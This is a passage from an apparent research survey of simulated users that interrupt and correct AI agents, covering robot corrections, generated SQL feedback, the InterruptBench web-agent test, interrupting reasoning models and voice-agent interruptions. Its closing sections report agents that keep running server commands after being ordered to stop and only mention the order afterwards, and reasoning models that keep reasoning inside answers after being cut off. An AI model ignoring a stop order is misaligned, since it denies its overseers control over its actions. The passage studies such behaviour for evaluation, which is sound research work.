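A speaker can also learn when to keep quiet. Sadler, Hakimov and Schlangen (2024), in *Learning Communication Policies for Different Follower Behaviors in a Collaborative Reference Game*, reversed the roles, so that the speaker learned and the follower obeyed fixed rules. Silence cost the speaker nothing, a "yes" or "no" cost 1 point of effort, a direction cost 1.1 and a description of the target cost 1.2. With T steps, total effort E and a limit of 30 steps, the reward was

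$$R = \frac{1}{2}\left[\left(1 - 0.9\,\frac{T}{30}\right) + \left(1 - 0.9\,\frac{E}{30}\right)\right] + b,$$

where b is again +1 or −1. One description lowers the reward by 0.018, while b differs by 2 between success and failure. If the episode takes equally long either way, a description is therefore worthwhile when it raises the chance of success by about one percentage point. Even this small cost had an effect. The trained speakers stayed silent in 31% of steps and still led the follower to the target in 92% of episodes.

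The simulated teachers rarely corrected the follower. Only 3% of their choices were rejections such as "Not this way", while 53% were descriptions of the target. The follower's rules probably explain this, because a rejection made it drop its plan and wait, whereas a new description gave it a new plan. A simulated user that learns only to get the task done may therefore be a poor test of whether an agent accepts correction.

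### Corrections after a robot touches the wrong object

*Language-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning to Solve Misunderstandings with Action Corrections* (Röder and Eppe, 2022) triggers a correction when a simulated robot interacts with a wrong object, which is a clearer sign of error than distance. In its environment, an extension of LANRO, the robot faces two or three objects on a table and gets an instruction such as "reach the cuboid". A synthetic instructor has complete information about the scene, and the program that checks whether the robot has reached its goal also detects wrong interactions.

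The instructor adds the correction to the original instruction instead of replacing it. If g is the instruction, c the correction and t_c the moment it arrives, the robot chooses its actions from

$$\pi(a_t \mid s_t,\, g)\ \text{ for } t < t_c, \qquad \pi(a_t \mid s_t,\, g \circ c)\ \text{ for } t \ge t_c.$$

Here s_t is the state of the table and g ∘ c is the instruction joined with the correction. The robot needs both because, after "grasp the cube" and "actually, the green", it has to combine the shape from the instruction with the colour from the correction. Otherwise it may grasp a green object that isn't a cube.

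In his doctoral thesis, *Language Grounding in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Goal-Oriented Robotics* (2026), Röder describes short correction templates that open with "actually", "sorry" or "no" and then name the right object. A second version rejects the wrong object, as in "no, not the red". Half of the episodes contained a correction. The others had only an instruction, so that the robot could first learn to follow simple commands.

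Röder and Eppe distinguish three causes of misunderstanding, and the robot is at fault in only some of these cases:

- **Ambiguity:** the instructor says "the cuboid" when there are two.
- **Lack of common ground:** the robot doesn't know a word, such as "azure", or mistakes an apple for a tomato.
- **A slip by the instructor:** the instructor says "red" but means "blue", and the robot correctly goes to the red object.

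The thesis defines the difference more precisely by comparing the outcomes that would satisfy the robot's goal before and after the correction. Following "Pick up the red object" with "actually, the cube" leaves fewer acceptable outcomes, so the second message supplies missing information. If the instructor then says "sorry, the blue object", none of the original outcomes is acceptable, and the robot has to abandon its goal. A single success rate for all corrections doesn't separate these two cases.

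Röder and Eppe report their results as learning curves for reaching and pushing. The robot learned to use corrections, though those that only rejected an object were slightly harder for it to learn. Since half of the episodes had no correction, a robot that ignored every correction could still succeed about half the time. In the pushing task with three objects, the robot needed millions of steps to do better than that. Röder and Eppe left out the tasks that were too hard for their method. No people took part as instructors or judges.

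### Learning the speaker's code

The follower in CoGRIP and the robot in LANRO each learned language from a rule-based speaker and were tested with that same speaker. Their high success may show only that they learned how that speaker uses words. If Sadler and colleagues had swapped "yes" and "not" in every message, during both training and testing, the 2023 follower should have learned just as well. But a person who then told it "not this way" would have sent it further in the wrong direction.

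With only two objects on the table, the robot could take an even simpler shortcut. Röder and Eppe point out that any correction then means "the other one". The robot could succeed by switching objects whenever the instruction grew longer, without interpreting the correction. A third object removes this shortcut, so the slow progress in the pushing task is more informative than quick success with two objects.

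Neither experiment included a second speaker with different wording and timing, though this would have been an easy check. Such a check can reveal a lot, as it did when the restaurant-booking system described earlier performed far worse with an unfamiliar simulator. Overfitting to one simulator is a smaller problem for agents built on language models, which can usually interpret "not this way" before the test begins, but it returns if developers train those agents against the simulator that later tests them.

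### A language model that can choose silence

In *Simulating User Agents for Embodied Conversational-AI*, Philipov, Dongre and colleagues (2024) replaced the fixed triggers with a language model. At each step of a household task, the model takes as input the user's goal and everything the user and the robot have said and done so far. It outputs either "observe" or a type of message, such as an instruction, a denial or negative feedback. Templates can turn the message type into a sentence.

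Philipov and colleagues compared the model's choices with those of people in TEACh, a dataset of about 3,000 sessions in simulated homes. In each session, one person gave instructions and another controlled the robot. The comparison used 181 sessions with 7,923 steps, and the person giving instructions spoke in 17.6% of those steps.

The main score is an F-measure, which differs from the success rate called F1 in MUG:

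$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

P is the share of the model's messages that came at a step where the person also spoke. R is the share of the person's messages that the model matched. The baseline in the table speaks whenever the robot has just spoken and at no other time. Scores are in percent.

| Robot's previous step | Baseline | GPT-4, no examples | GPT-4, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoke | 68.4 | 78.0 | 78.2 |
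| Acted | 0.0 | 21.3 | 23.7 |
| Observed | 0.0 | 27.7 | 33.4 |
| All steps | 37.7 | 42.0 | 43.4 |

The model timed its answers to the robot fairly well, but its best score for interrupting a busy robot was only 23.7%. A test of mid-task correction needs these interruptions.

GPT-4's main fault was speaking too often. Without examples, it sent 2,160 messages, compared with 1,418 from people, and only 752 of its messages came at the same step as a person's. The five examples may have encouraged it to speak, because Philipov and colleagues chose them so that "observe" was the right answer in at most two. In a live test, an overactive simulated user would help the agent more often than a person would, making the agent look better than it is.

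Even these scores depended on removing the robot's movements from the history. With the movements left in, the overall score was about 27% with or without examples. The model saw no images, so it could infer little about whether the robot was lost from text saying that the robot had moved. An appendix table gives 53.7% for a version that removed only the movements directly after a robot's question, but the accompanying text describes that version as similar or worse.

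Philipov and colleagues scored the type of message separately, assuming the model had spoken at the right time. GPT-4 reached 51.1% with examples, and RoBERTa, a smaller, older model they trained on TEACh, reached 62.5%. Always choosing "instruction" scored 26.5%.

Matching a recording step by step also penalizes small differences in timing. If the model speaks one step after the person did, the score counts both a miss and a false alarm, though either moment might have been reasonable. In a sample session from the paper, the robot asks whether to rinse a mug, then switches on the coffee machine before the user replies "dont". The reply is probably a late answer about rinsing, since the user next says the mug is clean, but it looks like an objection to the coffee machine. Without a second person's choices for the same sessions, nobody knows what score a human would get.

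The experiment used previously recorded TEACh sessions and never sent the model's messages to a robot. The results therefore show how closely the model resembled the recorded users, but not how a robot would respond to being interrupted.

### Later simulators

Newer simulators mostly use language models too, but many have better information about what the agent is doing. In *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026), the simulated owner of a home robot gets a summary of the robot's state at every step. While the agent is still mid-sentence, *τ-Voice* (2026), a test of voice agents, uses a language model to decide whether the user should interrupt. The simulated user in *HODAgent* (2026) can speak while a humanoid robot is on its way somewhere, and the software then sends a request to cancel the movement.

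A simulated user that reacts to the agent can change the results considerably. *Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, 2026) tested robots that help without being asked. Earlier methods that had looked strong against a fixed model of human behaviour did badly once a language model adapted the simulated person's behaviour to the robot's actions, and some created more work than they saved.

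Some simulators still use rules, however. *TurnFlow* (2026) found that a language model alone could drift from the scenario or reveal facts at the wrong time, while a pure template could not adapt to the agent. Its simulator therefore chooses what the user should do in a separate step that researchers can inspect. Language models read the state of the conversation before that step and word the user's message after it. Simulators that replay recorded coding sessions also treat speaking as a separate decision, with silence as the default.

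## Generated feedback on wrong database queries

A wrong database query is easier to diagnose than a robot's wrong turn, because a program can compare it with the right query and list the differences. The simulated user then has to turn this list into feedback a person might write. In *Learning to Simulate Natural Language Feedback for Interactive Semantic Parsing*, Yan, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) trained a language model to write this feedback and a second model to check whether each sentence describes the right change.

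The queries are in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data from databases. A person asks a question in ordinary language, and a program called a parser translates it into a query. This example comes from SPLASH, a dataset that Elgohary, Hosseini and Awadallah (2020) introduced in *Speak to your Parser*:

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Find all the locations whose names contain the word "film" |
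| Parser's query | `SELECT Address FROM LOCATIONS WHERE Location_Name LIKE '%film%'` |
| Intended edit | After `SELECT`, replace `Address` with `Location_Name` |
| Feedback | "Address is wrong. I want the name of the locations" |

The parser found the right rows but returned their addresses instead of their names. A correction model then reads a single feedback message and gets one attempt to write a new query, which counts as correct only if it matches the correct query.

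Ten annotators who didn't need to know SQL wrote the feedback in SPLASH. They saw the question, an overview of the database and a template-generated explanation of the query in plain language. A limit of 15 tokens (words or parts of words) encouraged them to describe the change instead of restating the question. Each annotation took about six minutes. A second group paraphrased the feedback, which brought the total to 9,314 examples.

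In a sample of 200 examples, 81.5% of the feedback messages fully described the correction, 13.5% described part of it, and 5% only rephrased the question. The performance of the best correction model in the study depended on the content of the feedback. It fixed 25.2% of the queries with the right feedback and 5.6% when Elgohary and colleagues shuffled the feedback between examples.

### Three ways to describe the error

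Yan and colleagues built three simulators by training T5, an existing language model that turns one text into another, on the human feedback in SPLASH. All three take the question, the explanation of the wrong query and the names of the database's tables and columns. They differ in how they receive the correction:

| Simulator | Additional input | Input for the film query |
|---|---|---|
| CWQES | The correct and wrong queries | Both queries in full |
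| DQES | A coded list of edits | In `SELECT`, remove `Address` and add `Location_Name` |
| TQES | The edits as a template sentence | "Find location name in place of address" |

Each simulator outputs a sentence of feedback. CWQES must identify the error by comparing the queries, while TQES only rephrases a description of it. DQES takes its list of edits from *NL-EDIT* (Elgohary, Meek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced a correction model that predicts edits instead of a whole new query.

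### Checking that the sentence requests the right edit

A fluent sentence can still ask for the wrong change. These two sentences contain exactly the same words:

- Find location name in place of address.
- Find address in place of location name.

The first sentence fixes the film query, and the second describes the parser's original mistake. BLEU, a score from machine translation, counts the short word sequences that a sentence shares with a reference. Half of the word pairs in the second sentence also occur in the first, so it would get a substantial BLEU score. The similarity score for the phone-screen neural user has the same weakness.

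Yan and colleagues designed an evaluator that compares each generated sentence with a template sentence describing the intended edit. They chose templates over human feedback as the reference because some of the human feedback was inaccurate or incomplete, and because a program can produce a template from the wrong and right queries.

The language model RoBERTa first turns every token in both sentences into a vector that depends on its context. Let T be the template, with N tokens, and C the generated sentence, with M tokens. A_nm is the cosine similarity between token n of the template and token m of the generated sentence. The basic score is

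$$s(T,C)=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\max_n A_{nm}+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max_m A_{nm}\right).$$

The first half matches each generated token against the template, so an irrelevant column name lowers it. The second half matches each template token against the generated sentence, so omitting part of the correction lowers it.

BERTScore, an existing measure, compares sentences in much the same way, but it tends to give high scores to any relevant sentence. Yan and colleagues therefore trained their evaluator to separate good feedback from bad. For each human message, they made 50 bad versions by replacing table names, column names or values with random ones. For example, "use location name instead of location description" became "use location name instead of document type description". The main part of the training loss is

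$$\max\bigl(0,\;\mu-s(T,C_{\text{good}})+s(T,C_{\text{bad}})\bigr),$$

with the margin μ set to 0.1. If the good sentence scores 0.60 and the bad one 0.55, the loss is 0.05. It reaches zero once the good sentence leads by at least 0.1. Other terms encourage each token to match only a few others and reward the model for aligning column and table names that appear in both sentences.

When the evaluator scores new feedback, it matches each token to at most one token in the other sentence. It also gives a weight of 0.9 to the part of the template that names the right item and 0.1 to the part that names the wrong one, because people often say what they want without saying what to remove.

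A question about dogs shows why the evaluator can work better than BLEU. The user wanted to know how many dogs had received any treatment, but the parser had counted the rows in a table of breeds. CWQES generated a correction to use the treatments table, but with that change alone, a dog treated twice would be counted twice. The correction from TQES also specified counting each dog only once. BLEU gave the incomplete correction 0.308 and the complete one 0.065, because the incomplete one copied more of the template's wording. The evaluator gave the complete correction the higher score, 0.529 to 0.468.

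However, the bad examples contain wrong names, not the right names in the wrong order, so the training doesn't show whether the evaluator would catch the reversed sentence about locations and addresses.

### How far people agreed with the evaluator

Yan and colleagues first tested how highly each measure ranked the human message among 50 corrupted versions. They used mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the human message, so a perfect score is 1. The evaluator scored 0.88, BLEU 0.57 and BERTScore 0.55. This comparison favours the evaluator because it was trained on the same kind of corruption.

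Computer science graduate students rated the three simulators' feedback on 50 examples, using a five-point scale from totally incorrect to correct, complete and easy to follow. The evaluator's rank correlation with these ratings was 0.19, compared with 0.08 for BERTScore and 0.03 for BLEU.

A correlation of 0.19 is weak, even if it is the highest of the three. If it was computed on all 150 sentences, its standard error is about 0.08, so the lead over BERTScore could be due to chance. The paper also doesn't report the ratings themselves, which would have shown how often people thought the simulators requested the right edit.

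This makes the evaluator's ranking of the simulators less convincing:

| Simulator | Trained evaluator | BERTScore | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| TQES | 0.535 | 0.884 | 0.125 |
| DQES | 0.518 | 0.882 | 0.134 |
| CWQES | 0.491 | 0.881 | 0.132 |

Yan and colleagues chose TQES for their other experiments. They suggest that it did best because it doesn't have to find the error itself and because T5 learned from ordinary text, not code. But TQES also receives the template sentence that the evaluator uses as its reference, which gives it an advantage over the other two. Its low BLEU score suggests that it does more than copy the template, but a direct comparison of the human ratings would have been stronger evidence.

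### What the feedback added to training

To test whether the simulated feedback was useful, Yan and colleagues collected about 2,400 errors from a second parser, EditSQL, and used TQES to generate feedback on them. They added these examples to the human SPLASH data to train a correction model. For comparison, they trained another model with template feedback on EditSQL's errors. They tested the models on feedback written by people. The table gives the percentage of wrong queries that each model fully corrected.

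| Training data | SPLASH test | EditSQL test |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 31.15 | 25.70 |
| Human and template feedback | 31.15 | 25.70 |
| Human and simulated feedback | 33.10 | 29.22 |

The gains are 2 points on SPLASH (17 more correct queries out of 870) and 3.5 points on EditSQL (10 more out of 284, judging by the percentages). Each result comes from one random seed, so another training run might give a somewhat different gain.

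Templates and TQES can be usefully compared because both describe errors by the same parser. Template feedback did not improve full correction and made partial correction of EditSQL's errors worse. This suggests that TQES's wording was closer to the human feedback in the test, at least in ways that helped the model learn.

Yan and colleagues also trained the simulator and evaluator on only 20%, 10% or 5% of SPLASH, then replaced the rest of the human feedback with simulated feedback. The resulting correction models performed about as well as one trained on all the human feedback. The evaluator gave these simulators scores of 0.516, 0.491 and 0.497, compared with 0.535 for the one trained on the full data. Templates also helped, but less than simulated feedback. This method reduces only the amount of feedback people have to write, since the simulator still needs the right query for every example.

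Better training results are weaker evidence that a simulator would make a fair test. A correction model learns from thousands of messages, so it can benefit even if some are wrong or unnatural. In a test, one bad message can decide whether the agent passes or fails. Artificial feedback can also be useful for training without resembling what a user would write. *NL-EDIT* generated 50,000 examples by introducing errors into correct queries and filling in feedback templates. Its correction model improved when it was trained on these examples first.

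### Would a real user have sent the message?

The evaluator is meant to confirm that a message requests the right change. It assumes the user has noticed the error and knows how to fix it.

SPLASH annotators were good at spotting errors. They recognised 96.4% of correct queries as correct. They also accepted 279 queries that differed from the official answer, and a manual check found that 95.5% of those were correct. But their instructions told them that something was wrong, and they could inspect a step-by-step explanation.

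Users may miss errors during ordinary work. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, gave ten people who knew SQL a tool based on GPT-4o and asked each to answer 12 questions. Of the 65 wrong answers they submitted, 34 came from queries that ran normally and returned plausible results. When asked how many authors were named Adam, four participants submitted a query that also counted people with the surname Adams and returned 39 instead of 21. Unlike these participants, a simulated user with the right query would object immediately.

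People who know that a query is wrong may still fail to fix it. In *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024), 26 participants with varying knowledge of SQL repaired wrong queries, with or without tools. They succeeded 56% of the time on average, but only 30% of the time on hard queries. Editing a query is harder than describing an error, so these figures don't directly measure the accuracy of spoken or written corrections. But they suggest that a simulator that is always right is a poor model of some users.

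Yan and colleagues made feedback easier to simulate by removing 805 SPLASH examples in which the parser had missed or added an entire subquery, a query within a query. Human feedback on these errors was especially noisy. In one example, the user wanted studios that had never made a film with the director Walter Hill. The parser returned studios that had made a film with any other director, including studios that had also worked with Hill. The annotator's feedback was "don't repeat". An agent that did well with the simulator might still struggle with such feedback.

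The wording of feedback also depends on what the user sees. The SPLASH explanations express SQL's `GROUP BY` as "for each", and the 2021 study found that annotators never wrote "group by" in their feedback. People who saw the SQL might describe the same error differently. The evaluator can't be used to check this, because it compares the feedback with a template rather than with what users of a particular interface write.

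Errors found in real use may be harder to correct than artificial ones. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared deliberately damaged answers with more natural examples. With feedback, a large model resolved 95.6% of the artificial problems and 89% of the natural ones, while a smaller model resolved 77.9% and 53%. The large model fixed 86.3% of the artificial problems even without feedback, so its high success rate on them is weak evidence that it uses corrections.

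More recent simulated database users mostly answer questions. In *BIRD-INTERACT* (2025), a language model classifies the agent's question and then answers it using the relevant part of the correct query. *ABISS* (2026) uses several models to decide whether a question is relevant, and its simulated user refuses attempts to extract the answer. *ARCS* (2026) adds multiple-choice questions and ones that ask the user to select a value. Like the newer phone benchmarks, these designs test clarification rather than correction.

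### Corrections of movement

*Generating Language Corrections for Teaching Physical Control Tasks* (Srivastava, Goodman and Sadigh, 2023) presents CORGI, a model that also writes corrections by comparing an attempt with a correct example, but for a human learner. CORGI takes a student's trajectory (a record of movement over time) and an expert's, and writes advice such as "make it all a bit bigger".

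Srivastava and colleagues collected 2,023 corrections from crowdworkers for three tasks: drawing characters, parking simulated vehicles and making body movements. A large language model wrote three paraphrases of each correction. Their model, CORGI, uses a small network to turn each student or expert trajectory into 20 vectors. It inserts these after the words "student" and "expert" in a prompt for GPT-2, an older language model. Training left GPT-2 unchanged and adjusted the small network so that its vectors made GPT-2 more likely to produce the recorded correction.

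The team then asked participants which feedback would help the student most. In direct comparisons with human-written corrections, participants chose CORGI's 58% of the time for drawing, 60% for parking and 45% for movement. Only the parking result differed significantly from an even split. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that people may have preferred CORGI's clearer and more formal wording, so the result doesn't show that its advice was more accurate.

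A drawing experiment tested whether the advice worked. Sixty people had three attempts to match a hidden expert drawing. Everyone saw a score, but a third also received CORGI's corrections, a third received random corrections, and a third received none. From the first attempt to the third, scores rose by an average of 1.84 points with CORGI and fell by 0.17 with random corrections and 0.20 without any. The difference was suggestive but missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.1). Still, comparing CORGI's corrections with random ones tests whether feedback is useful more directly than asking people which sentence they prefer.

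## Scripted interruptions of web agents and orders to stop

A simulated user can also interrupt with a message written before the agent starts work. *When Users Change Their Mind* uses such messages in InterruptBench, a test of web agents from April 2026. Each message contains something the agent needs for the task, so the test measures how well an agent takes in new information partway through. Responding to an order to stop is different, and other experiments from 2026 test it.

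### How InterruptBench scripts the user

The tasks come from WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 human-checked tasks on self-hosted versions of five kinds of website: a forum, a code-hosting service, a map, an online shop and a shop's management system. A program determines whether the agent succeeded by checking its answer, the final web address or the state of the site.

For each task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote three altered versions of the request, each with a later message that repairs it. The table illustrates this with an invented task, "List the orders from March 2023 that cost more than $100."

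| Kind | First request | Later message |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | "List the orders from March 2023." | "Only the ones over $100, please." |
| Revision | "List the orders from May 2023 that cost more than $100." | "Sorry, I meant March." |
| Retraction | "List the orders from March 2023 that cost more than $100 and used a coupon." | "Forget about the coupon." |

The messages had to meet three constraints:

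- **Consistency:** the first request and the later message together mean the same as the original request and lead to the same answer.
- **Necessity:** without the message, the answer would be different.
- **Authenticity:** the message sounds like a real user or customer.

The first constraint lets InterruptBench reuse WebArena-Lite's automatic checks. The researchers read all the messages to confirm that each was necessary. They did not compare them with messages from real users, so the realism of the messages depends on how well Opus 4.5 imitates a customer.

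### When the message arrives

The agent first works through the altered request without any message, and the software counts its actions. The software then replays the first 60% of those actions, delivers the message and lets the agent continue.

Because the replay uses the agent's own actions, the agent has to deal with its own earlier choices. Unlike some newer simulators, InterruptBench's simulated user doesn't react to the agent's progress. It sends its message at the same relative point whether the agent is lost or nearly finished, and it doesn't object if the agent ignores the message.

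The main measure is the share of tasks the agent completes within k actions of the message:

$$SR(k)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}[\tau_i\le k]$$

N is the number of tasks, and τ_i is the number of actions the agent takes to complete task i after the message. The indicator 𝕀 is 1 if τ_i is at most k and 0 otherwise, so a task the agent never completes adds nothing.

In the addition test, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 50% of tasks within ten actions of the message and 55% within thirty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from about 40% to 44%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 33% to 38%. Agents that used the new information successfully usually did so within ten actions.

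### Results for six models

The next table gives success rates in percent, calculated from the paper's counts. "Without" refers to the run in which the agent never gets the message, though the program still checks the result against the original task. (The captions of two appendix tables reverse the labels for tasks won and lost. The figures here follow the main table, whose labels agree with the success curves.)

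| Model | Addition, without | Addition, with | Revision, without | Revision, with | Retraction, without | Retraction, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.3 | 55.2 | 2.4 | 53.9 | 30.3 | 51.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.3 | 44.2 | 4.2 | 41.2 | 26.1 | 38.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5 | 38.2 | 4.8 | 37.0 | 17.6 | 37.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 11.5 | 29.7 | 1.8 | 26.1 | 16.4 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3 | 8.5 | 26.7 | 0.6 | 26.1 | 20.0 | 28.5 |
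| Mistral-Large-3 | 8.5 | 21.8 | 2.4 | 17.6 | 12.7 | 19.4 |

Every model did better with the message. The revision results are the clearest evidence that the message's content mattered, because an agent looking for the wrong month's orders will rarely find the right ones by accident. The gain is also less likely than in MUG to come from getting another try, since the message arrives before the agent finishes and doesn't reveal that an attempt has failed.

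The retraction messages were often unnecessary, despite the second constraint and the team's review. Opus 4.5 completed 50 of the 165 tasks without being told to drop the extra condition. Some of those conditions may not have changed the answer, or the agent may have ignored them.

Opus 4.5 wrote the messages and also scored highest in the test. It may follow its own phrasing more easily than the other models do. Repeating the test with messages written by a different model would show how much this affects the scores.

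### The addition test, task by task

The paper pairs each run that had a message with the run on the same task that had none. These are the counts for Opus 4.5 in the addition test:

| | Succeeds with the message | Fails with the message | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds without the message | 21 | 1 | 22 |
| Fails without the message | 70 | 73 | 143 |
| Total | 91 | 74 | 165 |

Opus 4.5 completed 22 tasks without the interrupting message and 91 with it. With the message, it completed 70 tasks that it had failed without it, and failed only one that it had completed without it. The other models each failed between two and five tasks that they had completed without the message.

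The message changed the average number of actions by less than one for every model. Its effect on the amount of text the models wrote varied more, from 38 extra tokens per task for Qwen3 to 1,699 for Haiku 4.5. Haiku 4.5 wrote most of its extra text on tasks that it failed both with and without the message, averaging 2,624 extra tokens on those tasks.

When the message turned a failure into a success, the agent rarely needed extra actions. On those tasks, Opus 4.5 took 2.2 fewer actions than it did without the message, and Haiku 4.5 took 2.3 fewer. The paper's text says that Haiku 4.5 needed 6.67 more, but in its table that figure is for the three tasks that Haiku 4.5 lost.

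### Several messages in one task

In a harder version, the first request has a mixture of faults. It may omit one detail, misstate another and add an unnecessary condition, and up to three later messages then correct it. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed after each number of messages.

| Model | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.5 | 21.2 | 36.4 | 41.8 |
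| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.2 | 15.2 | 33.3 | 41.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.5 | 19.4 | 33.3 | 38.8 |
| Qwen3 | 4.2 | 11.5 | 18.8 | 23.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.8 | 12.1 | 21.2 | 20.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 3.0 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 13.9 |

DeepSeek's drop from 21.2% to 20.6% at the third message is a difference of one task, 34 instead of 35, so it could easily be due to chance. The paper presents the drop as a sign that later messages can interfere with earlier ones.

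The steady rise suggests that either many of the repairs were optional, as in the retraction test, or the runs with fewer messages started from requests with fewer faults. If all the runs on a task had started from the same request with three faults, and every repair had been necessary, one or two messages should have achieved almost nothing, but Opus 4.5 completed 36.4% of tasks after two.

### The old address in the "From" box

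In one example from the paper, an agent accepts a message in words but does not act on it. The user asks whether walking or driving to Carnegie Mellon University takes longer. The agent opens the map's directions page, enters downtown Pittsburgh as the starting point and clicks "Go". The user then says the trip starts at Randyland.

In the failed run, the agent leaves the old starting point in the "From" box. It may acknowledge the message, but it still reports travel times from downtown. In the successful run, it replaces the address, has the map recalculate both routes and then answers.

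MUG's static screens couldn't reveal this kind of failure. On a real website, an earlier choice can remain in a form, a filter or a shopping basket after the agent has agreed to change it. If the agent had said "Understood, starting from Randyland", a test that scored only its reply to the user would have counted the failed run as a success.

The example is also close to a correction. InterruptBench classifies it as an addition because the user had left out the starting point, but the agent had already guessed one and had to undo something it had done. The paper describes its messages as leaving earlier progress valid. That isn't quite true here, or in a revision where the agent has already filtered orders by the wrong month.

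### The missing run

InterruptBench reports no run in which the agent gets the full request at the start, although the original WebArena-Lite requests could be used for one. Opus 4.5 failed 74 tasks in the addition test. Without a full-request run for comparison, nobody can tell how many of those tasks were too hard for it anyway and how many it failed because the missing detail came late.

After each of the paper's three kinds of interruption, the agent ends up with the same 165 tasks, and Opus 4.5 completed 91, 89 and 85 of them. Replacing a wrong detail should disrupt its work more than adding a missing one, so the similar totals suggest that task difficulty was the main limit on how many it completed.

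The team also delivered the message at four different points in the task. Opus 4.5 did better when it came later, completing 47.3% of tasks when the message arrived 20% of the way through and 57.0% when it arrived 80% of the way through. Sonnet 4.5 fell from 47.3% to 42.4%. The paper concludes that large models do better with late messages and smaller ones do worse, but some of its figures look like copying errors. Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek have the same scores as each other on all five sites at three of the four points, and so do Qwen3 and Mistral at the last point.

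In the three-message test, by contrast, Opus 4.5 ended with 41.8%, about 10 to 13 points below its single-message results, even though the underlying tasks were the same. Receiving the information in pieces may have hurt it, and the more heavily altered requests may also have been harder to restore to their original meaning. A single late message probably did little harm to Opus 4.5's results, but only a run with the full request could confirm that.

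Newer agents also fail many web tasks when nobody interrupts them. In *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a different set of tasks, the best agents, running Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol, each completed 62.3%. InterruptBench's six models are older, so its scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

Even with a full-request run, InterruptBench wouldn't test whether agents accept being stopped or overruled. None of its messages is an order to abandon the task. They make the task possible to complete, so an agent that cared only about finishing would have every reason to use them. A high score shows that an agent can take in information during a task, but not what it would do if the user told it to leave the task unfinished.

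### Interrupting a model's reasoning

In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) interrupted models as they reasoned through mathematics and programming problems, before they gave an answer. They changed a detail in each problem and restored it with an update partway through, much like a revision in InterruptBench. Unlike InterruptBench, they compared the results with the model's performance on the original problem without interruption.

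Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the update came late. One cause was what Wu and colleagues call self-doubt, in which the model questions whether the update is right and continues with the old version. In one example, the update changes a range of scores from "0 to y" to "1 to y". The model rereads the problem and switches repeatedly between the two ranges instead of adopting the new one.

Wu and colleagues then added a sentence after the update, written as if by the model, confirming that the update came from the user. This eliminated the failures on two easier sets of mathematics problems and reduced them on harder ones. The models could use the same information once they accepted its source, so some of the failures came from distrust of the message.

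The study also tested two kinds of time pressure. When Wu and colleagues cut off the reasoning and demanded an answer, some models kept reasoning inside the answer, for example in code comments. Some answers were up to ten times as long as usual. When they told the models to hurry, some abandoned their reasoning almost at once, and accuracy on hard problems fell by up to 30%.

Most of the models had open weights, because the method requires access to the reasoning as the model writes it. The models used no tools or websites, so they had no outside actions to undo.

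### Interruptions that should change nothing

All of InterruptBench's messages are meant to change what the agent does, so the test can't detect an agent that reacts too strongly. *IHBench* (Tang, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) includes interruptions that require no change. It tests voice agents in 45 synthetic conversations that follow a set procedure, such as processing an insurance claim. Across these conversations, the simulated caller interrupts the agent 428 times while it is speaking. A language model judges the agent's next reply after each interruption against criteria written for that interruption.

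In 60 cases the caller says only something like "mm-hm", and the agent should continue its sentence from where it broke off. OpenAI's models did this 7% to 31% of the time. They often restarted the sentence, thanked the caller for following along or moved on to something else. Google's Gemini 2.5 models succeeded in 62% to 68% of cases, but its newer Gemini 3 and 3.1 models succeeded in only 13% to 32%.

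Only 25 of the interruptions are corrections, all of them to the caller's own earlier mistakes, such as giving the wrong email address. The OpenAI and Google models passed 52% to 76% of these, with margins of error of 13 to 20 points. In one bad reply, the agent accepts the new email address but skips the next step, which was to send the summary.

The judge agreed with human annotators on 71% of the decisions about how well agents recovered, while the annotators agreed with each other on 73%. Single verdicts are therefore uncertain, but the judge and the annotators ranked the five models in the human study in the same order. *IHBench* scores only the next reply, so it doesn't show whether an agent still uses the new email address later in the call.

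### Telling an agent to stop a server check

Munirathinam tested how an agent responds to a message that opposes its task. The agent connects to a server and checks its disk space, memory, workload and busiest programs, then writes a summary. After the agent runs its first or second command, a message tells it to run no more commands, report what it has done and return control to its operator.

In the first experiment, half of the 40 runs delivered this message in the conversation, and the other half added it to the output of the agent's latest command. The agents ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

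| Where the stop order appeared | Agent mentioned it | Agent stopped |
|---|---|---|
| In the conversation | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| In the command's output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

None of the agents stopped when ordered to. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, which was roughly the rest of the check. When the order appeared in the conversation, they typically finished their work and then mentioned that they had been told to stop. A test that looked only for an acknowledgement would have passed these agents even though they didn't obey.

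A later experiment again put the stop order in the command's output. GPT-4o-mini stopped in none of 20 runs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20. Without a stop order, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed the check in all ten runs, so it wasn't just finishing early when given the order.

These experiments are small, and the models are old by the standards of late 2026. With 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for Gemini 2.5 Flash is 56% to 94%. The task is also short and harmless. An agent that runs two more read-only commands and then reports the order may be finishing up rather than defying it, and Munirathinam's measure doesn't distinguish the two. Continuing would matter more if the next command deleted files or sent money.

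### Stop orders for newer models

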